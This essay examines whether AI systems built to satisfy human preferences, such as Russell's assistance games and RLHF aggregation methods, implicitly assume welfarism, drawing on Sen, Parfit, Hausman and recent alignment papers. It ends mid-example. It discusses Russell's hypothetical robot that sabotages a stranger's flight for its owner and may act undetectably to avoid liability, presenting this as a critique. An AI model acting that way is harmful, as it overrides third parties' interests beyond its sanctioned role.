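# Welfarism as an unstated premise of AI systems built to satisfy preferences

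## Preference-satisfaction targets and welfarism explained

Welfarism is the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it, meaning how well their lives go for them. Philosophers and economists have debated it for decades, mostly in connection with utilitarianism and public policy. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because, under one influential family of proposals, AI systems would aim to bring about what people prefer and leave all other values to the people they serve. Such an aim is a preference-satisfaction target. Researchers who propose these targets seldom mention welfarism. Whether they still rely on it depends on how preferences relate to welfare.

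### Russell's three principles

The best-known target of this sort comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the standard model of AI, as Russell (2019) describes it in *Human Compatible*, designers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. The trouble is that people are bad at writing down what they want. A capable machine will pursue a mistaken objective as hard as a correct one, and may resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Russell proposes three principles instead:

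1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preference" broadly, to cover everything a person cares about, however far off in time. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a future life you might lead, you could say which life you would rather have, or that you don't mind. A preference in Russell's sense is a comparison of that kind. In the technical version, given in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), people rank lotteries over complete futures, where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability attached to each.

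A person's preferences between lotteries can turn their ranking of outcomes into numbers. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If A is assigned 1 and C is assigned 0, B must be assigned 0.5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, such numbers, called utilities, exist for every outcome, and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. One of these conditions is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Utilities measure how strongly a person prefers an outcome, but the construction doesn't guarantee that they also measure how well the person's life goes.

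A preference also differs from a choice. A chess player who blunders into a lost position chose the losing move, but a machine that inferred a wish to lose would be wrong. So the third principle requires a theory of how people make mistakes, which Russell admits is a serious research problem.

### How a machine learns what people prefer

The formal version of the three principles is the assistance game. In the simplest case, it has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same payoff. Only the human knows how the payoff depends on what happens. The robot begins with a probability distribution over the payoffs the human might have, revises it as the human acts, and picks whatever action does best on its current estimate. Asking a question or waiting for permission can be the best action. The human knows that the robot is learning and can teach it. Economists study a similar arrangement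 between employers and employees, but Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the robot, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own.

Uncertainty about the owner's preferences can give a robot a reason to defer. Suppose a household robot could throw out a pile of old letters. It assigns a 60 per cent probability to the owner welcoming this (a payoff of +10) and 40 per cent to the owner hating it (−10). Acting at once has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot announces its plan and leaves the owner free to switch it off, the owner will stop it in exactly the bad cases. The expected payoff is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot waits. This reasoning comes from the off-switch game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. As Rohin Shah explains in a newsletter summary of Russell's book,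 the result weakens if the owner sometimes makes the wrong call, because a robot that is fairly sure of the payoff may then do better by going ahead.

The robot is uncertain only about what the human prefers. The first principle fixes in advance that it should satisfy those preferences. Russell considers giving a machine probabilities over rival moral theories, but is not convinced that the idea makes sense.

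Developers of language models use a simpler method. They show people two outputs and ask which is better, fit a reward function that scores the chosen outputs higher, and then train the model to produce outputs with high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, writes that most AI systems deployed at scale rest on the assumption that a system which follows human preferences will also follow human values. The usual statistical model of the person making the comparison allows for some error:

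P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

Here U is the utility the person attaches to each output, and β measures how reliably they choose the better one. With β = 1 and a utility gap of 2, they pick the better output about 88 per cent of the time. When β is 0, they choose at random. The same mathematics applies whether the person is comparing two answers on a screen or two whole futures, which are very different tasks.

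### One user or everyone

The discussion so far has involved only one human. Chapter 9 of *Human Compatible* turns to the harder case of more than one, starting with what Russell calls loyal AI, a machine that attends to its owner's preferences and ignores everyone else's. In his example, Harriet owns a robot named Robbie. She has forgotten her twentieth-anniversary dinner, which is at seven, and has agreed to meet the secretary-general at half past seven. Robbie solves the problem by arranging for the secretary-general's plane to be delayed, and the secretary-general apologises and offers to have lunch the next day instead.

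Harriet's own preferences would rule this out if she cared about other people, but nothing else in the target does. Russell has little hope that the law would prevent it, because making Harriet liable for whatever Robbie does gives Robbie a reason to act in ways nobody can detect.

The alternative is a machine that serves everybody. Russell first suggests giving everyone's preferences equal weight and maximising the sum of utilities, which is the utilitarian rule. Adding up utilities and judging acts by their results are both separate commitments from welfarism. But suppose Harriet comes home starving, and Robbie tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell concludes that Robbie will need some loyalty to the owner, perhaps in proportion to what she paid.

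The delayed plane counts differently under the two targets. Loyal Robbie gives the secretary-general's evening no weight unless Harriet minds about it, while a Robbie who serves everyone weighs the loss of utility against Harriet's gain. Many people would object instead that it is wrong to sabotage a stranger's travel, whatever the effect on total utility. That objection can enter the calculation only as somebody's preference, and Russell accepts this. In his account, people who believe strongly in a moral rule get some weight because their unhappiness when someone breaks it is a real consequence, but the weight is not infinite.

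### Preferentism

Russell's proposal is one member of a larger family. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the family preferentism and set out four theses:

1. Human behaviour is well modelled as an approximate attempt to maximise the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
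3. An AI aligned with one person should act so as to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. An AI aligned with several people should act so as to maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this set of theses, which they describe as a cluster of views that no single theory unites. They estimate that most approaches to alignment adopt two or more of them. The first two theses are about how to describe people and machines, and are compatible with any view about what is valuable. The third and fourth set a target, but neither contains the word "welfare". A designer who accepts all four has said what the machine should maximise, but not what makes the result good. Economists' standard answer is that satisfying preferences is a proxy for welfare, which is good in itself, and Li traces this answer into alignment research.

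### Welfare and the theories of it

A person's welfare is what is good *for* that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes welfare from other kinds of goodness. The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. Giving money to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Welfare can also be negative, as in a life of unrelieved agony.

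Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three groups, following an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give you whatever experiences you liked best for the rest of your life, without your knowing you were plugged in. Many people think they would be worse off inside it. Hedonists reply that this intuition may be untrustworthy, and the encyclopedia concludes that philosophers have dismissed hedonism too quickly.

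Desire theorists hold that welfare consists in getting what you want. Someone in the experience machine who wants to write a great novel has not written one, so the theory fits most people's judgment that their life is lacking something. Economists adopted this view for a more practical reason. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed. But people can want things that do them no good. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a powerful craving every morning, which a free and unlimited supply then satisfies. If each satisfied desire made a life better, getting addicted would be a good idea. Desire theorists therefore count only some desires, for instance those about one's life as a whole, or those a person would still have if fully informed.

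On an objective list theory, certain things such as friendship and knowledge make a life go better, whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Critics find this elitist. Desire theorists and list theorists divide most clearly over John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who is fully informed about her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some desire theorists accept that this is the best life for her, while a list theorist can say that she is wasting her life.

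A preference-satisfaction target fits best with a desire theory, but it is also compatible with the other two theories. A hedonist might favour the same machine, believing that people are the best judges of what they enjoy. Whether preferences measure welfare is disputed, not least because preferences in Russell's sense cover far more than the life of the person who has them.

### Welfarism

The economist Amartya Sen defined welfarism in *Equality of What?* (1979) as the view that we can judge how good an outcome is by looking only at the utilities people have in it. If every individual fares exactly as well in one outcome as in another, a welfarist must call the two outcomes equally good, even if only one contains a broken promise or an unpunished murderer. Utilitarians, who add up the utilities, are welfarists, and so is someone who ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares.

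Welfarism is appealing because it is hard to see why anything should matter if it makes no difference to anyone. Punishment is a difficult case for it, because a welfarist has to count a penalty that harms an offender and helps nobody as a change for the worse, even if the offender deserves it.

Whose welfare counts is a separate question. Russell's machine is built to serve humans, so it takes animals into account only through humans' concern for them. Giving animals weight of their own would mean building machines that give animals more weight than people do, a position Russell thinks is hard to sustain. Someone who believes that a hen's suffering matters in its own right will find this much too narrow, but may still be fully welfarist, since they want only to count the welfare of more individuals. A critic of welfarism thinks that some things other than anyone's welfare matter, and would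 still think so if the machine counted every creature that can suffer.

### Why designers choose preferences

Russell says the reason for building on preferences is that AI researchers have no business deciding what people should prefer, which is a reason that has little to do with theories of value. People who hear about the project tend to ask whose values will go into the machine, and what entitles a well-off Western scientist to choose them. Russell replies that no one's values go in. A robot in a vegetarian household learns not to cook meat there, but it doesn't become a vegetarian, and it will cook meat for neighbours who borrow it for a party. Safety is another reason, since values are hard to get exactly right and a mistake could be catastrophic.

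Other designers may have a more philosophical reason. If things are valuable only because somebody cares about them, a machine has no standard to follow other than preferences.

Doubting objective value is a position on what is good, but wanting to avoid imposing values is not, and does not by itself make a designer a welfarist. A designer who only wants to avoid imposing values could privately believe that an ancient forest is precious whether or not anyone benefits from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that a person can hold a highly élitist view of what makes a life go well and still oppose every kind of paternalism. The machine, however, acts on the objective it has, whatever its designer believes, and that objective gives the forest no weight beyond what people's preferences give it. Russell has since voiced a related worry at an Oxford colloquium in February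 2025, where, as Cheng reports in *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, he said that many AI researchers implicitly make utilitarian assumptions when they program algorithms.

Does a machine that aims only to satisfy preferences thereby treat welfare as the only thing that can make one outcome better than another?

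## Welfarism separated from adding up and from judging acts by results

When Russell told the Oxford colloquium that AI researchers make utilitarian assumptions, he could have meant any of three things. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, break utilitarianism into welfarism, sum-ranking and consequentialism. Write w₁(x), …, wₙ(x) for the welfare of each of n people in outcome x, and G(x) for how good the outcome is. The three claims are then:

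- **Welfarism:** G(x) = F(w₁(x), …, wₙ(x)). F can be any function.
- **Sum-ranking:** F(w₁, …, wₙ) = w₁ + … + wₙ. One list of welfare levels is better than another if its total is higher.
- **Consequentialism:** an act is right if and only if no other available act has an outcome with a higher G.

Sen and Williams treat welfarism, sum-ranking and consequentialism each as a decision to ignore certain facts. Welfarism reduces everything about n people to n numbers, one for each person's welfare. Sum-ranking adds these numbers into one total, so it makes no difference who has what. Consequentialism then judges acts, rules and institutions by the same limited information about outcomes, so someone judging an act need not know who did what to whom. They write that individuals then matter about as much as individual petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption.

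### Holding one claim without the others

Many people accept welfarism but reject adding up welfare. Economists often read John Rawls's theory of justice as a rule for picking the outcome that is best for the worst-off person, and Sen and Williams cite this as an example of welfarism and consequentialism without adding up. Someone else might add up welfare and then subtract something for every injustice, which keeps the adding up but gives up welfarism. A person can also judge acts purely by their outcomes while counting broken promises among the things that make an outcome bad. Sen's *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979) similarly leaves consequentialism unchallenged while criticising the rest of utilitarianism.

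Welfarism without consequentialism is harder to explain. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1990), who defends utilitarianism, compares two people. One makes a great personal sacrifice to try to save a dying stranger, but uses the wrong method out of ignorance and hastens the death. The other tries to kill somebody for fun and accidentally does some good. Most of us think better of the first person. Ng replies that we can assess motives and consequences separately, and that welfarism need only cover the consequences. Limiting welfarism in this way also leaves room for side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do even when crossing them would produce a better outcome.

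### Five people and a bundle of letters

Four people want to read a fifth person's private letters. Suppose the numbers here measure welfare on a scale that allows comparisons between people, with the owner listed first:

- letters stay closed: (10, 4, 4, 4, 4)
- letters opened: (2, 7, 7, 7, 7)

Opening them lowers the owner's welfare by 8 and raises each reader's by 3. Total welfare is 26 if they stay closed and 30 if they are open, so sum-ranking favours opening them. With only two readers, it would favour keeping them closed, because the readers' combined gain of 6 would be smaller than the owner's loss.

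It is tempting to blame the adding. If we look at the worst-off person instead, closing wins, because somebody is at 4 when the letters stay closed and the owner is at 2 when they don't. This looks like protection for privacy, but now make the owner better off to begin with, and leave everything else as it was:

- letters stay closed: (20, 4, 4, 4, 4)
- letters opened: (12, 7, 7, 7, 7)

The owner still loses 8 and the readers still gain 3 each. Opening the letters raises the total from 36 to 40 and the worst-off person's level from 4 to 7, so both rules now favour opening them.

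No other egalitarian rule will do better. Moving 3 units from the owner to each reader turns (20, 4, 4, 4, 4) into (8, 7, 7, 7, 7), which has the same total and is far more equal. Giving the owner 4 more units then hurts nobody and produces (12, 7, 7, 7, 7). Anyone who favours both equalising transfers and gains that hurt nobody must therefore prefer opening the letters. The worst-off rule protected the owner's privacy only because the owner was going to end up with low welfare.

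If we keep the addition but drop welfarism, we can define goodness as total welfare minus 5 for each violation of privacy. Closing now wins by 26 to 25 when the owner starts at 10, and by 36 to 35 when the owner starts at 20. The penalty is crude, but it applies because these are someone's private letters, and it doesn't depend on the owner's wealth. Someone who drops consequentialism instead can agree that opening the letters has the better outcome and still hold that nobody may open them.

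A welfarist might object that losing one's privacy lowers one's welfare by much more than 8, and that may be true. If the loss were 13, sum-ranking would favor keeping the letters closed when there are four readers, whose gains total 12. A fifth reader with the same curiosity would bring the gains to 15, and sum-ranking would then favor opening the letters.

### Pure and impure welfarism

Philosophers also distinguish pure from impure welfarism. For a pure welfarist, the value of an outcome depends only on how much welfare each individual has. Impure welfarists also count other facts about welfare, usually how equally people share it or whether they deserve it. Pure welfarists are suspicious of counting equality because it is a relation between people and is not itself good for any of them.

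These labels don't match Sen's definition exactly. We can work out how equal an outcome is from the list of welfare levels, so an egalitarian who ranks outcomes by that list is still a welfarist in Sen's sense. But we can't work out desert from the list, because (20, 4, 4, 4, 4) is the same whether the person at 20 is a saint or a blackmailer. Anyone who discounts undeserved welfare therefore needs information that F does not take as input. In the letters example, a concern for equality counts against the owner, who starts at 20, and a concern for desert helps the owner only if the readers' enjoyment is undeserved.

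### How AI proposals combine utilities

In AI proposals, the inputs to F are utilities instead of welfare levels. A rule that ranks outcomes by utility profiles alone is formally welfarist, whatever the preferences are about. Ng calls this preference welfarism and distinguishes it from "welfare welfarism", in which the inputs are how happy people are. Most recent proposals for combining many users' preferences are formally welfarist but use different functions for F.

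A large share of these papers average people's utilities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes high average utility as a minimal requirement for a model whose users disagree, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) calls it a natural goal. With a fixed population, averages rank outcomes the same way totals do, so averaging is sum-ranking. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends averaging as following from widely accepted axioms. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) appeals to John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a society's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences.

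Any such rule has to compare utilities between people. Adding them requires a gain of one unit to mean the same for everybody, while a rule based on the worst-off person requires utility levels to be comparable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction supports neither comparison, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten leaves that person's preferences unchanged. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which is a substantive claim about how much each user can count.

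Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, leave the choice of F open. They want AI systems to take account of everyone affected, not only the operator, and borrow from economics the social welfare function, a formula that scores each option by the utilities of everyone in society. A Benthamite function adds the utilities with equal weights, and a Rawlsian one counts only the utility of the worst-off person. Korinek and Balwit concede that these functions may miss deontological considerations, meaning duties and prohibitions that do not depend on results. They say a designer could include these as a penalty but would struggle to decide its size. The penalty of 5 for opening the letters has this problem, because any penalty above 4 is enough with four readers, but with five it must exceed 7.

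A milder egalitarian rule multiplies utilities. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare a response worth 2 to every user with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The averages tie, but the product is higher for the first response. Multiplying still favors opening the letters, by 4,802 to 2,560, even when the owner starts with a utility of 10.

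In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built the worst-off rule into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their method infers groups of users from patterns in the comparison data, fits a separate reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group scores lowest. In their test case, most users wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and a minority wanted concise ones. A model trained on a single reward became very positive but did not meet the minority's preference for brevity. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes the worst-off-first method as the field's standard approach to fairness, but finds that the minority's scores get worse as its share of the population shrinks. The method also protects groups rather than individuals, so it does not help a user who is served badly in a group that is served well overall.

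Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise the weighted total of welfare on condition that nobody's welfare falls below a set floor, such as what that person would get if the model chose between its options at random. Mathematically, this amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. In data on 2,387 people's preferences over chatbot responses, maximising the plain total left some of them worse off than random choice would have. Floors prevented this but reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it more.

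These floors prevent low utility. A floor of 3 forbids opening the letters if that would leave the owner at 2, but allows it if the owner would be left at 12. A floor set at each person's present level would protect the owner in both cases. It would also protect a snooper who already reads the letters every evening, since making him stop would lower his utility.

Not all of these systems are clearly consequentialist. Russell's machine is, because it ranks whole futures and picks the act with the best prospects. But an annotator comparing two chatbot replies is comparing two acts, and might mark one down for containing a lie even if the lie is harmless. RLHF can therefore pass on a rule about conduct to a model, but only as firmly as the annotators' choices express it.

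### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Developers who pool everyone's comparisons often don't think of themselves as choosing an F at all. The training procedure applies a rule regardless, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly likens the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, to a hidden ballot box. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the rule is the Borda count, a voting method named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda score is its average success against the alternatives:

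Borda(a) = average over alternatives b of P(a random person prefers a to b)

Halpern and colleagues prove that a response with a higher actual win rate ends up with a higher reward. Training adjusts each response's reward until the win rate the model predicts for it, averaged over the responses it is compared with, equals its actual win rate, and the predicted win rate rises with the reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable reward for every response.

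Borda scores can diverge sharply from average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20 per cent gain 20. Mentioning them raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but most comparisons favour omitting them, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

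One approach is to learn a range of scores for each response and train on the low end, which resembles looking after the worst-off. A test of this approach used data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, and prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25 per cent of these prompts, and the version using low-end scores did so for 13 per cent.

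Oddly, the ranking of two responses can also depend on a third. Suppose three people prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to C to A. Between A and B alone, A wins by three votes to two. When C is added, A gets 60 per cent of the votes against each rival, for an average score of 0.6. B gets 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, for an average of 0.7. B now ranks above A, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

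The Borda count is therefore not strictly welfarist, because a welfarist F must rank A against B using only people's utilities in those two outcomes. The departure is small, since two responses that everyone likes equally still get equal scores, and preferences are the only inputs. If the five people in the letters case simply vote, opening the letters wins four to one, however badly off the owner is.

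Real reward models can also fail in a way no sensible welfarist would defend. They have to score responses nobody has rated, so they cannot adjust each reward freely. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Luise Ge and colleagues that a linear reward model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one.

Much of the recent theory asks how far pooled training falls short of the best average. Gölz and colleagues measure this by distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average that the trained model achieves, in the worst case. The answer depends on β, the reliability of people's choices. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

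(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only 40 per cent of the attainable average. For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad as for the best method, and it can grow exponentially with β when training must keep the model close to its original behaviour. But *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF gets close to the best possible average when the comparisons come from the same distribution as the model's own outputs. Otherwise, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

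Brodkey and colleagues use the information a chatbot has about its users to give different groups different responses. Their method matches the best possible bound on distortion for every listed group at once. On ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a leading method that treats all users alike. They still measure success within each group by average utility.

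Egalitarian rules need more than one comparison from each person. Halpern and colleagues point out that, with only one each, a population that doesn't care looks identical to one split evenly between two passionate camps, because each response wins half the time in both. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart and to maximise whatever F the designer chooses.

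### The utility monster

Robert Nozick's utility monster (1974) is a creature that gets far more welfare out of any resource than anyone else does. Suppose a monster and four people can share what they have, which gives welfare levels of (20, 15, 15, 15, 15), with the monster's listed first, or give everything to the monster, which gives (100, 0, 0, 0, 0). The totals are 80 and 100, so under sum-ranking the four people should get nothing.

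A welfarist can refuse to leave someone with 0. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off will share, since 15 is better than 0, and so will someone who multiplies utilities, since a single zero makes the whole product zero. But giving priority to the worst-off can produce a tiny gain for one person at a large loss to everyone else. If spending everything on one incurably ill person would raise them from 1 to 1.1, the rule prefers (1.1, 2, 2, 2, 2) to (1, 50, 50, 50, 50). These cases are good reasons to be careful about F, the function that combines individual welfare levels, but not to think that something besides welfare matters.

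For a machine serving millions of users, anyone with extreme enough preferences could be something like a utility monster. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. They also show that the Borda count tends to give extreme utilities less weight than averaging would. This limits the monster's influence, but it is also what hurt the low-income students. Gölz and colleagues confine utilities to the range from 0 to 1, which caps what any single user can gain.

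Much of the criticism of utilitarian AI likewise concerns F, the rule for combining utilities. Chakraborty and colleagues object that a single reward model lets majority preferences override those of minorities, and a designer can meet that objection by combining utilities differently. Welfarists can also accept the complaint that Robbie has no right to delay a stranger's plane, whatever the totals, if they give up consequentialism. In the letters case, the owner who starts at 20 is the best-off of the five, so an egalitarian F strengthens the case for opening the letters. Someone who thinks the letters should stay closed must either count facts other than welfare in judging the outcomes or deny that the better outcome determines what the readers may do.

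## Whether serving preferences means treating only welfare as valuable

In the letters case, every number measured welfare. A preference-satisfaction machine would use utilities instead. Suppose the four readers are desperate to know what the letters say, but each thinks private letters should stay private and, on balance, prefers that these stay closed. Opening the letters would raise the readers' welfare but lower their utility. The machine would therefore keep the letters closed, even though it gives privacy itself no weight. It isn't obvious whether such a machine treats only welfare as valuable.

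### The argument in steps

The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. A preference-satisfaction target ranks outcomes solely by how far they satisfy people's preferences.
2. How far an outcome satisfies a person's preferences is the same thing as that person's welfare in it.
3. So the target ranks outcomes solely by people's welfare.
4. The target's ranking is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better.
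5. So the target treats welfare as the only thing that can make one outcome better than another.

Step 1 is true by definition, step 3 follows from 1 and 2, and step 5 follows from 3 and 4. Only steps 2 and 4 are open to dispute, and both depend on why satisfying preferences matters. If welfare consists of satisfied preferences, the argument succeeds. If preferences are judgements about what is good, like ballots, step 2 is false. If preferences matter because people are entitled to decide certain things, step 4 is false, because one can do what someone has decided without thinking the result better.

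According to Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Russell takes it as axiomatic that the right act maximises the fulfilment of preferences, and he counts that fulfilment as welfare, so ethics becomes a matter of prediction and optimisation. Tasioulas suspects that something close to this view is the default among leading people in AI. It appeals to scientists who spend their working lives optimising measurable quantities, and governments and companies follow a version of it that uses wealth as a proxy for satisfied preferences. He complains that Russell hardly acknowledges in his book that the theory is contestable.

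The evidence for this diagnosis is one book and a plausible story about scientific training. Tasioulas adds that people who reject utilitarianism, or have never heard of it, can still be influenced by it, which makes the diagnosis hard to refute. Russell's stated reason for satisfying preferences, that researchers shouldn't decide what people prefer, isn't about welfare. But Tasioulas is right that the goal needs a defence, and different defences commit a designer to quite different views of what matters.

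### Preferences as welfare itself

A desire theorist can accept step 2 more or less as it stands. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* defends the view that satisfying a person's informed preferences constitutes welfare and is not merely evidence of it. A designer who agrees is a welfarist and may have no objection to being one.

Satisfying people's preferences may not make their lives better, because some of their preferences are about things that have nothing to do with their own lives. Parfit imagined meeting a seriously ill stranger on a train. You come to want the stranger to recover, then you part and never hear of each other again. Years later the stranger recovers. Your preference has been satisfied, but it is hard to believe that your life has gone any better. More information wouldn't change this, since you could know everything about the illness and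 still want the recovery for the stranger's sake.

Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that no definition of "preference" makes the preference theory of welfare correct. If a preference is defined as a ranking by expected benefit to oneself, it is true only by definition that people prefer what they believe is good for them. In everyday speech, we often contrast what people would prefer to do with what they think they ought to do. If satisfying preferences in that sense were welfare, doing one's duty against one's preferences would always make one worse off, which is too strong. Economists define preferences as total rankings, which take in everything the person thinks relevant, including duty. Hausman thinks this is the only definition a preference theory of welfare could use, but denies that satisfying such preferences constitutes welfare. Russell's preferences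 over complete futures are also total in this sense.

Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) argued that people's choices don't always show what is best for their own welfare. In one example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this was unfair, but when asked which he would have taken, he says the small one, which is the one he got. His complaint suggests that he would have chosen the small apple even though he would have been happier with the large one.

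If the first boy would have taken the small apple because he enjoys seeing his friend pleased, he has nothing to complain about. Sen calls this sympathy, meaning that other people's welfare affects one's own. But the boy's annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of politeness or fairness while wanting the large one. That would be commitment, which in Sen's definition involves choosing an act that one believes will bring one less welfare than another available act. A machine that treated the boy's polite choices of small apples as a measure of his welfare would infer that small apples were best for him.

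Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy threatens the orthodox theory of rational choice less than commitment does. An economist can count a friend's pleasure among the things a person enjoys, but a person acting from commitment knowingly chooses to be worse off. Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with Sen that preferences shouldn't be inferred directly from choices, but would keep a single notion of preference and study what goes into it, whereas Sen wants several notions. This difference matters little for a machine, because whichever vocabulary its designer adopts, a person's total ranking includes commitments and so can't be a measure of that person's welfare.

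Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, propose as a fallback that preferences are only evidence of welfare, and good evidence when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, adds that economists can use preferences this way whatever theory of welfare they hold, or without one. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) objects that somebody still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence available.

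Step 2 is false on the evidential account, but a designer who builds a machine to satisfy preferences because they are the best available evidence of welfare is still a welfarist. Such a designer would have to discard many preferences. For example, a person's wish to give a kidney to a stranger is little evidence of what would be good for the donor. A machine that used preferences only as evidence of each person's own welfare might help because the stranger would benefit, but it would have no reason to give weight to the donor's decision. That is an odd way to treat people if the machine was supposed to defer to them.

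### Preferences as judgements about what is good

A voter can support a higher tax on her own income without expecting to enjoy paying it. If preferences, like her vote, can be about more than what a person would enjoy, people can prefer that others' rights be respected or that forests survive, and a machine that satisfies their preferences will serve those aims too.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which are about how one's own life goes, from all-things-considered preferences, which are a person's overall ranking of outcomes, moral views included. The preferences a developer collects may be neither. In their example, a developer asks users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The answers are a reasonable guide to users' immediate welfare but not to whether the model should generate such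 stories, because the developer didn't ask about the law or the authors. The same people might well have said no to a differently worded question.

Annotators are often asked which of two outputs is more helpful, less harmful or more truthful. They can answer without wanting either output, just as a judge at a dog show can rank dogs without wanting to own one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback, as developers use it, teaches a model to meet standards, and that preferences serve only as data about what those standards require. If they are right, step 2 fails for much of this training. A weakness of this approach is that annotators can apply a standard badly. If most of them fail to notice that an image is sexually demeaning, pooling their judgements will teach the model that it is harmless.

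The same person can also want one thing as a shopper and another as a voter. Sagoff uses himself as an example in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, an essay on American environmental policy. He had a couple of traffic tickets fixed, which saved him fifty dollars, and at the next election he helped vote out the corrupt judge. He speeds but wants the police to enforce the speed limit. He loves his car and hates the bus, but votes for candidates who promise to tax petrol and spend the money on public transport. He says we try to get what we want for ourselves as consumers, and what we think is right or best for the community as citizens.

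A robot that learned Sagoff's preferences from his behaviour, including his votes, would have far more data on him as a consumer than as a citizen, because he drives every day but votes only every couple of years. The economist Stephen Marglin, whom Sagoff quotes, remarked that one might even argue on welfare grounds for overruling people's political preferences in favour of their market ones. If only Sagoff's own welfare mattered, the robot might be right to do this and keep getting his tickets fixed.

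Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, thinks that Sagoff draws the line between consumers and citizens in the wrong place. People who consume in private also share the belief that consumption is good, and defend it in public against those who would rather protect a river. The conflict is then between two sets of values that citizens hold, and citizens have to settle it by argument. Keat also points out that valuing a clean river need not be a moral judgement. One person values it because she enjoys walking beside it, and another says that polluting it would be wrong whether or not he ever goes there. The first is talking about her own welfare, so an analyst who records both values as private wants misunderstands only the second. A machine would need to distinguish the two people, which could be difficult because both might sign the same petition.

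### Formal and substantive welfarism

If preferences are judgements, a preference-satisfaction target is still formally welfarist, because it ranks outcomes by utility profiles alone. It need not be substantively welfarist, meaning that it need not treat the welfare of individuals as all that matters. The two can even conflict. Suppose three heirs could keep or break a promise to a relative who has died. None of them stands to gain or lose anything, and we can leave aside whether the dead have welfare. Two of them would rather keep it, simply because it was a promise, and the third doesn't mind:

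- promise kept: welfare (5, 5, 5), utilities (6, 6, 5)
- promise broken: welfare (5, 5, 5), utilities (5, 5, 5)

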